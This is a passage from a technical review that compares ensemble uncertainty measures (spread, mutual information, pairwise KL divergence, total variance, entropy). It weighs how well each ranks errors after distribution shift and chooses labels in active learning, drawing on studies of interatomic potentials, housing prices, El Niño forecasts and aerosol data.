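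Surrogate entropy would have produced the same selective prediction curves, so the results do not show whether exact mixture entropy would do better or worse. None of these tests compares how well spread and exact mutual information, or total variance and exact mixture entropy, rank regression errors after a shift. The QUEST experiments do not make these comparisons either, because their main measures used the true density and their selective prediction data was not shifted.

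A single network's predicted noise can even rank errors in reverse order. Blørstad and colleagues trained networks on ten years of daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne and tested them on the final part of the series. The single network's error fell as they included more of the predictions with high predicted noise. This did not happen with the ensembles.

### When members extrapolate alike

A better formula for disagreement can't help if the ensemble members extrapolate from the training data in the same way. Suppose two models of bus journey times have no records from three in the morning and both extend the late-evening pattern. They predict journeys of 20.0 and 20.2 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but the bus takes a longer route at that hour and needs 35 minutes. The error is about 15 minutes, yet the spread is only 0.1 minutes, the mutual information is about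 0.001 nats and the expected pairwise KL divergence is 0.0025 nats.

The total measures can also fail, because they then depend almost entirely on the predicted noise. The networks may predict a lot of noise at three in the morning, but nothing ensures that they will.

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure in models of carbon. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them much faster than a full quantum-mechanical calculation can. The training and test data together contain 4,788 arrangements from diamond, graphite, and single- and double-layer graphene.

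They built four ensembles of 100 models each. Each ensemble varied one thing across its members: the resampled training data, the dropout pattern, the random starting weights, or the point in a single training run at which the model was saved. The networks do not predict noise, so the spread of their predictions is the only measure of uncertainty.

On test arrangements similar to the training data, the four ensembles had typical energy errors of about 6 to 9 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The ensemble trained on resampled data had the strongest correlation between spread and error, but its spread was often too small, especially for forces. The dropout ensemble had a weaker correlation, but its average spread matched or exceeded its average error.

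To test the ensembles on unfamiliar data, Kurniawan and colleagues stretched and compressed the crystals and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical ones. The deliberately strained graphene in the training data was strained by at most 3%, while the test went to 10% and later to 20%. As the crystals moved away from the training data, the spread at first rose modestly, more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened in all four ensembles and all three materials, although graphene and graphite showed it only in the 20% test. For diamond, most of the true energies were more than one standard deviation from the ensemble mean even within the 10% range.

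The repeating unit of graphene's lattice is normally about 2.5 ångströms wide. The ensemble trained on resampled data had a fairly large spread when the lattice was compressed to 2.3 ångströms, but a smaller one at 2.0, which is much further from the training data. Ranking by spread would therefore treat the more compressed lattice as the less uncertain of the two.

Entropy would not have corrected this. If every network had the same fixed variance, the surrogate measures would rank the arrangements in the same order as ensemble spread. Exact mutual information would too, as long as the spread was small compared with the noise. Learned variances could change the ranking, but only if they happened to rise on the unfamiliar arrangements.

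Kurniawan and colleagues examined whether the cause was the networks' activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at −1 and 1. If its outputs reach those limits far from the data, the predictions may stop responding to the input. The outputs in the last hidden layer were at the limits at 2.0 ångströms and more varied at 2.3. But they were also at the limits for normal graphene, where the model works well, so reaching them can't be the whole explanation. SchNet, a graph neural network with a different design, also had too little spread on unfamiliar arrangements, and in some cases its spread levelled off.

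More dropout increased the spread for stretched diamond but had little effect on it for compressed diamond. When the researchers switched off 80% of the units, the networks predicted nearly constant energies. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that spread can reveal that a model is extrapolating but does not reliably show how far.

### The size of errors after a shift

Spread can also be far too large after a shift. Blørstad and colleagues created a shift in a dataset of 20,640 Californian districts, where the target is a house price. They found the two most influential features and moved every district in the lowest or highest 2.5% on either one from the training data to the test set. These districts make up about half of the test set.

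The deep ensemble and the BatchEnsemble had ten members each. Blørstad and colleagues scaled the data to run from 0 to 1. The last column of the table divides the square root of the average total variance by the root mean squared error, so a value of 1 means the predicted uncertainty is the right size on average.

| Model | Error after shift | Average spread variance, before → after | Average total variance, before → after | Stated size ÷ error, after shift |
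|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.18 | 0.001 → 0.386 | 0.011 → 0.417 | 3.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.18 | 0.001 → 0.073 | 0.013 → 0.111 | 1.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.54 | 0.013 → 0.176 | 0.024 → 0.226 | 0.9 |
| Single network | 0.54 | 0 → 0 | 0.011 → 0.044 | 0.4 |

The deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble both had an error of about 0.10 before the shift, close to what their total variance implied. Afterwards the error less than doubled, but the deep ensemble's spread variance rose to 0.386. Predictions between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so on some districts the members must have predicted prices outside the scaled range. The rise in variance is strong evidence of a shift but a poor guide to the size of the error. BatchEnsemble had the same error with less than a fifth of the spread variance, so a larger rise in variance under shift isn't necessarily better.

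In the river-flow data, by contrast, the spread was several times too small. Enlarging every spread after a shift would have helped there but made the Californian results worse.

The tests of the full predictive distribution also gave conflicting results for California. The deep ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood after the shift, but the single network had the best calibration scores. Those scores compare how often the true price falls inside intervals of different widths with how often it should. A few enormous errors can dominate the squared error but barely affect the calibration scores, because each miss counts once however far away the true price is.

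The second dataset describes 442 patients with diabetes, and the target is the progression of the disease after a year. The same procedure raised the deep ensemble's average spread variance only from 0.000 to 0.001, and its total variance from 0.026 to 0.027. Its error also stayed about the same. Spread failed to detect the shift here, but as a guide to the error it was right not to rise. Malinin and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they argued for judging uncertainty by errors.

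### Entropy for noise and variance for disagreement

Entropy and variance can be used together. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, used entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and variance for epistemic uncertainty in predictions of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. Predictions that run through the northern spring are harder for every known model. High aleatoric uncertainty is therefore appropriate for these predictions and doesn't imply that a network's training was inadequate for them, although high disagreement between networks does suggest this.

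McAfee and Barnes used 100 simulations of the Earth's climate from 1850 to 2100 that include strong future warming. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks on data ending in 1949, 2024 and 2098, and tested all three on separate simulations of the whole period. Each network uses three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds to predict the state of the Pacific in each of the next 24 months. McAfee and Barnes subtracted the average of the simulations from the inputs, so the shift is a change in how the climate varies around its trend, not the warming itself.

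Disagreement between ensemble members reliably indicated the growth in errors as the simulated climate moved away from the training period. Aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable under this shift and behaved counterintuitively. A forecaster who relied only on predicted noise would therefore have had a worse guide to errors in the warmer climate, where good warnings matter more.

McAfee and Barnes divided an index of Pacific temperatures into four classes with equal shares of the historical data, from La Niña (cold) to El Niño (warm), so the target is a class rather than a number. The entropy is the ordinary entropy of four probabilities, which lies between 0 and log 4 (about 1.39 nats) and avoids the main drawbacks of differential entropy.

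Their measure of disagreement is the variance of the networks' probabilities for each class, summed over the four classes, so it is not ensemble spread either. The value is 0.5 if half of the networks are certain of El Niño and the other half of La Niña, and it is also 0.5 if they are split in the same way between two neighbouring classes. Like mutual information, this measure does not depend on how far apart the predictions are. The results therefore support separating noise from disagreement after a shift, but they do not show that spread is better than mutual information for a numerical target.

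Like spread variance, the measure equals the members' average error minus the ensemble's error, in this case using the Brier score, the squared error of class probabilities. This is the ambiguity identity applied to each class. The ensemble's advantage over its average member therefore grew with the disagreement as the climate shifted. In the historical period, accuracy improved little beyond about 10 to 20 networks.

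McAfee and Barnes do not compare the sizes of the two measures, which is wise because the measures are on different scales. A bus forecast that gives mean member entropy in nats and spread in minutes has the same problem. A dispatcher can use the entropy to find noisy journeys and the spread to find journeys on which the models disagree, but if the two were added, the ranking of journeys would depend on whether the spread was in minutes or seconds.

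## Evidence with few labels and few ensemble members

An uncertainty measure can also go wrong when the ensemble has few members, because any measure of their disagreement is then a noisy estimate. Having few labels (known target values) is another cause, since the networks learn both the target and its noise poorly. Training more networks takes only computing time, but collecting more labels may take months of measurement.

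### Sampling error of the spread

Other random starting weights would have produced other networks, so the spread of five members is only an estimate of the spread of a very large ensemble. Suppose the members' means at one input are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. The sum of their squared deviations from μ̄, divided by τ², then follows a chi-squared distribution with mean M − 1 and variance 2(M − 1). The relative standard deviation of s² is therefore √(2/(M − 1)). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so the relative error of the spread is about

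½ √(2/(M − 1)) = 1/√(2(M − 1)).

The last column of the table gives the chance of ranking two inputs in the wrong order when their true spreads are 1 and 1.5 and their sampling errors are independent.

| Members | Relative error of the spread | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 37% |
| 5 | 35% | 23% |
| 10 | 24% | 12% |
| 20 | 16% | 4% |

Halving the error in a five-member ensemble's spread takes 17 members. The error can be larger in practice because the members' means may not follow a Gaussian. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the error with five members is roughly 50%. Errors in the spread also tend to be in the same direction at neighbouring inputs, because the same networks produce them. If five networks happen to make similar predictions about buses at 3:00 a.m., they will probably do so at 3:30 too, so the ensemble can look too certain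 across a whole region of inputs.

The spread variance is also too low. On average it is (M − 1)/M times the correct value, which is 20% too low for five members. This factor is the same at every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

When the members predict the same noise σ and their means are close together, mutual information is approximately s²/(2σ²), so it has the same relative error as s². For five members this is 71%, twice the relative error of the spread s. But squaring the spread doesn't change the order of inputs, so spread has no advantage for ranking inputs with equal noise.

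Mutual information is too low on average for any finite ensemble. Entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average distribution is at least the average of the entropies, so the mixture entropy of M randomly drawn members is on average at most that of a very large ensemble. The mean member entropy has no such bias. When the members' means are far apart, mutual information is close to its ceiling of log M, so it varies less from one ensemble to another but falls further below its value for a very large ensemble. If the means vary with a standard deviation ten times that of the noise, that value is 2.31 nats, and if the ratio is a hundred, it is 4.61 nats. Five members can give at most 1.61 nats in either case.

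Total variance is steadier when noise dominates and the members agree on how large the noise is. For the rush-hour bus, with a noise variance of 16 and a true spread variance of 4, five members estimate the total variance to within about 14%.

### One overconfident member

As the example of B showed, a single overconfident member can dominate the expected pairwise KL divergence. In the formula for Gaussian members, the logarithms cancel over all ordered pairs, as Fishkov and colleagues show. Averaging what remains over the second member of each pair gives

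expected pairwise KL divergence = ½ [ (1/M) Σₘ (V + (μₘ − μ̄)²)/σₘ² − 1 ],

where V is the total variance. The cause is that each member's own predicted variance is in a denominator.

Suppose five members predict that a bus will be 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11 minutes late, each with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The next table shows the effect of reducing only the middle member's standard deviation.

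| Middle member's standard deviation | Spread | Mutual information | Surrogate mutual information | Expected pairwise KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1,300 |

Mutual information approaches a limit of about 0.69 nats, which it reaches when an observation is always enough to tell whether it came from the middle member. The surrogate has no limit, but it rises by only 0.46 nats for each further factor of ten, while the pairwise divergence rises about a hundredfold.

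This makes the pairwise divergence erratic in small ensembles. If one network in a hundred is this overconfident at a given input, about 5% of five-member ensembles contain such a network and give the input a very large score, while the rest give it an ordinary one.

Few labels make the problem more likely, because a flexible network can fit a small training set almost exactly and then predict almost no noise near it. A minimum variance limits the effect. The networks in *CAAL* add one millionth to every predicted variance, which prevents division by zero but still allows a standard deviation of 0.001. A higher minimum would make the largest divergences depend partly on the value the researcher chose.

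### Equal disagreement, unequal noise

A direct test of an uncertainty measure with few labels would train ensembles on smaller and smaller random subsets of the data and check, at each size, how well the measure ranks the errors on one fixed test set. In active learning, the measure is used to choose which points to label, and the score depends on how good the next model is, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the measure works with few labels.

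The measures differ most in how they treat noise. For example, one ensemble member might predict a delay of 0 minutes for each of two buses, while the other predicts 2 minutes for each. Both members predict a standard deviation of 1 minute for the quiet bus and 4 minutes for the noisy bus.

| Measure | Quiet bus | Noisy bus | Bus it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either |
| Mutual information | 0.34 | 0.03 | Quiet |
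| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 1.00 | 0.06 | Quiet |
| Total variance | 2 | 17 | Noisy |
| Mixture entropy | 1.76 | 2.84 | Noisy |

The quiet bus is the better choice, because one noisy journey time gives little information about the average. The earlier formula for the value of one more record, s⁴/(s² + σ²), shows that the variance of the estimated mean falls by 0.5 for the quiet bus and by 0.06 for the noisy bus.

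Dividing by the noise can also penalize noisy inputs too heavily if squared error matters, as the comparison of the rush-hour and late-evening buses showed. The formula for one more record can be written as s² × s²/(s² + σ²), the spread variance times a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise rises.

*CAAL* proposes a similar selection rule. It rescales the spread variance and the average member variance from 0 to 1 over the unlabelled inputs, then multiplies the first by one minus the second. An exponent β on the noise factor sets how strongly noise counts against an input, and β = 0 selects by spread alone.

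All of these rules except spread rely on the predicted noise, which is uncertain when labels are scarce. Training with the negative log-likelihood can mistake unlearned structure for noise, so a region that is merely hard to learn may look noisy, and selection by mutual information then tends to avoid labelling points there. To reduce this problem, *CAAL* trains the mean on squared error and stops the variance loss from adjusting the part of the network that outputs the mean. The variance loss still affects the shared layers, with a weight of 0.1.

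### Labels spent on noise

The experiments in *CAAL* have three prediction targets, all properties of airborne particles. Two measure how evenly chemical components and light-absorbing material are spread across the particles in 1,000 simulated scenarios. For these, training started with 100 labelled scenarios and added 30 in each of 20 rounds. The third target is the amount of coating on soot particles measured around Beijing. Labels were less scarce for this target, since training started with 2,903 labelled samples from 2013 and added 250 per round from the following four years.

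The table compares selection rules that use the same kind of ensemble and the same training loss. R² is the share of the target's variation that the model explains, and each value is the best over all rounds. "Labels needed" is the share of all training labels required to match a model trained on the full set.

| Selection by | Chemical: R² | Labels needed | Optical: R² | Labels needed | Coating: R² | Labels needed |
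|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread variance | 0.737 | 61% | 0.713 | 78% | 0.719 | 62% |
| Surrogate mutual information | 0.741 | 58% | 0.694 | Not reached | 0.714 | 65% |
| Total variance | 0.725 | 71% | 0.706 | Not reached | 0.729 | 84% |
| Random choice | 0.731 | 68% | 0.692 | Not reached | 0.723 | 71% |
| Full training set | 0.697 | 100% | 0.712 | 100% | 0.710 | 100% |

Total variance, which *CAAL* lists as the entropy baseline, needed more labels than random choice on the chemical and coating targets, while both epistemic measures needed fewer. This is expected if selecting points by total uncertainty wastes labels on noisy ones.

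However, choosing inputs only for low predicted noise gave the lowest R² of any rule on the chemical target (0.618). Choosing them by the product of disagreement and low noise gave the highest R² on both the chemical target (0.762) and the coating target (0.734). This rule worked well for β between about 1 and 5, but at β = 10 it rejected too many informative inputs.

Werner and Schmidt-Thieme also found that total uncertainty was a poor guide to which points to label. They used four tabular datasets, on Parkinson's disease, superconductors, a robot arm and diamond prices. They started with 200 labels from each, set a budget of 800 or 1,200 labels, and repeated every experiment 30 times. Selecting points by the standard deviation or entropy of a single network's predictive distribution performed especially badly. A single network has no disagreement to measure, so these scores reflect only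 the noise it predicts. The better methods compared several Monte Carlo dropout runs, so they differed from the single-network methods in both the model's output and the formula applied to it.

### Spread against the entropy-based measures

The results in *CAAL* do not settle whether spread or mutual information chooses better labels. Surrogate mutual information had the higher R² on the chemical target, and spread did on the other two. In a longer run that used up all the simulated scenarios, surrogate mutual information overtook spread on the optical target, with 0.725 against 0.718. On the chemical and coating targets, the difference in labels needed was one round.

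Reporting the best R² over many rounds also tends to inflate the score, because a single lucky round can set it. On the chemical target, random selection reached 0.731, while training on every label gave only 0.697. More data should not make the model that much worse, so chance probably accounts for much of this gap. The difference between spread and surrogate mutual information is only 0.004, so it could also be due to chance.

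Changing the training loss also changed which measure did better. On the chemical target, surrogate mutual information did better with five of the seven losses and spread with the other two, with gaps of up to 0.014. When the networks output the natural parameters of a Gaussian, both measures did much worse than random choice, with an R² of about 0.60 against 0.66. Fishkov and colleagues used those parameters in all their reported experiments.

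Werner and Schmidt-Thieme tested several ways of comparing dropout runs. When they chose one label at a time and scored the models by negative log-likelihood, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between consecutive runs ranked best on average. The divergence from each run to the average distribution ranked second, and the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy ranked third. These last two measures are equal when summed over all runs, by the same identity that gives mutual information its two forms, so any gap between their results must come from chance or numerical details. The paper's appendix concludes that the two measures differ, but it compares individual terms rather than the sums.

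None of their measures is the spread of the predicted means. The one based on standard deviation subtracts the next run's distribution width from each run's width and adds up the differences. As printed, this sum reduces to the first run's width minus the last run's, so it averages zero over repeated runs at any input. It also does not use the predicted means.

The study also tested a measure more similar to spread, the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it equals the distance between their means, in the units of the target. The earth mover's distance ranked below the divergence-based measures, which is some evidence for measuring disagreement relative to noise.

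In *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, Willow, Park and colleagues (2025) used surrogate mutual information to choose training data for a flexible, drug-like molecule. Their networks predict the molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, with a variance for each. They trained an ensemble on 500 arrangements of the atoms simulated at 300 kelvin, then added between 10 and 200 arrangements from simulations at 600 or 1,200 kelvin. They chose half of these added arrangements by the mutual information score for energy and half by the score for forces.

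With 10 additions from the 1,200 kelvin simulation, choosing by surrogate mutual information gave an energy error 11% lower and a force error 17% lower than random choice. It performed best at every number of additions tested and matched random choice with about half as many. Choosing the highest variance also beat random choice in most cases, but by less. Choosing the arrangements geometrically furthest apart did worse than random choice.

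Avoiding noisy labels probably doesn't explain this success. The labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which give nearly the same answer each time, so there was little noise to avoid. The predicted variance must mostly reflect what the networks could not fit. The advantage shrank as labels accumulated. After 200 additions, surrogate mutual information and random choice had similar errors at 600 kelvin, although a clear difference remained at 1,200 kelvin.

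### When scores become probabilities

Fishkov and colleagues compared the widest range of measures. They started with about 200 labels from each of six tabular datasets, with targets such as the release year of a song, the output of a power plant and the popularity of a news article. The ensembles consisted of small networks with 100 units per hidden layer. The table gives average ranks by negative log-likelihood over the datasets and five runs, and lower ranks are better.

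| Selection by | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic-score epistemic measure, with a Gaussian surrogate | 12.60 | 2.19 |
| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 13.90 | 1.33 |
| Spread variance | 16.00 | 5.21 |
| Total variance | 16.67 | 5.03 |
| CRPS epistemic measure | 17.20 | 3.58 |
| Surrogate mutual information | 17.33 | 5.97 |
| Twice the spread variance | 17.50 | 3.67 |
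| Mean member entropy | 19.13 | 2.20 |
| Random choice | 20.50 | 5.89 |

The expected pairwise KL divergence, which is the epistemic measure based on the log score, ranked 13.90. The corresponding measure based on squared error is twice the spread variance and ranked 17.50, while the spread variance itself ranked 16.00. Doubling a score does not change the order of the inputs, but the method draws inputs in proportion to the exponential of their scores, so the change of scale alone moved the rank by 1.5. For comparison, the pairwise divergence and the spread variance differ by 2.1 in rank.

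This way of drawing inputs also puts mutual information at a disadvantage. Exact mutual information lies between 0 and log M, so one input can be at most M times as likely as another to be drawn first. The exponential of the surrogate is √(V/g), where g is the geometric mean of the member variances. It equals 1.22 for the five members with equal noise in the earlier example and 1 for members that agree completely, so the selection is close to random.

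The pairwise divergence has no such limit. When one of those five members had a standard deviation of 0.1, the score rose from 0.5 to 13.3, which makes the input more than 300,000 times as likely to be drawn first. The method then, in effect, takes the highest scores. Surrogate mutual information might do better if the highest scores were always taken, so its rank of 17.33 is weak evidence against it.

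A quadratic-score measure has the best rank in the table, although it had one of the worst scores in selective prediction. It gives much higher values to inputs with little predicted noise, which hurt its ranking of errors but may help in choosing which inputs to label. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since the measure's pairwise version ranked only 16.10. The quadratic score's total and aleatoric measures ranked between about 29 and 33, far worse than random choice.

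### What mutual information estimates

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that mutual information can be a highly inaccurate estimate of how much predictive uncertainty more data would remove, though researchers often treat it as that amount. The paper argues that it can still be useful for choosing data. The true reduction is the entropy of the current predictive distribution minus the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. Mutual information instead subtracts the ensemble members' current mean entropy, which depends on what the members have learned so far.

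For the rush-hour bus, both members predict a standard deviation of 4 minutes, which gives a mixture entropy of 2.92 nats and a mutual information of 0.11 nats. If the members have overestimated the noise and the true standard deviation is 1 minute, unlimited data would lower the entropy to 1.42 nats. This fall of 1.50 nats is about fourteen times the mutual information. If the true standard deviation were 6 minutes, the entropy would rise by 0.29 nats. Mutual information is never negative, so it cannot be used to predict this rise.

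Spread has the same weakness. If the true standard deviation is 1, the total variance would fall by 19, from 20 to 1, but the spread variance is only 4. The objection is therefore not a reason to prefer spread to mutual information.

According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, mutual information is often better understood as an approximate measure of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. A measure can estimate the long-run reduction badly and still correctly rank labels by how informative they would be now. Active learning needs only this ranking if it selects the points with the highest scores.

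But information about parameters isn't always useful for prediction. If the bus company will never run a bus at three in the morning, a record from that hour could reveal a lot about the network's weights without improving any prediction the company needs. Neither mutual information nor spread accounts for which inputs the model will be used on, so choosing inputs by either measure can waste labels on irrelevant ones.

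### Matching the measure to the loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends starting from the decision that the prediction will inform and the loss from getting it wrong. The measure of uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best decision under the model's current beliefs. This gives variance for squared error and entropy for log loss, as in the scheme based on scoring rules, so people with different losses have reason to use different measures on the same ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) supports the same approach.

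The active learning results partly fit this advice. Fishkov and colleagues and Werner and Schmidt-Thieme scored their models by negative log-likelihood, and in both studies a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence did better than measures based on distance. When Werner and Schmidt-Thieme scored the models by mean absolute error instead, Coreset did best, narrowly ahead of the divergence between consecutive runs. Coreset chooses inputs far from those already labelled and doesn't use predicted uncertainty. In *CAAL*, where the score was based on squared error, spread beat surrogate mutual information on two of three targets.

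The molecular results are an exception. Willow and colleagues scored their models by root mean squared error, yet surrogate mutual information did better than choosing the highest variance. Which label will reduce a loss most depends on the current uncertainty as measured under that loss, but also on how much noise the label contains and how far its effect extends to other inputs.
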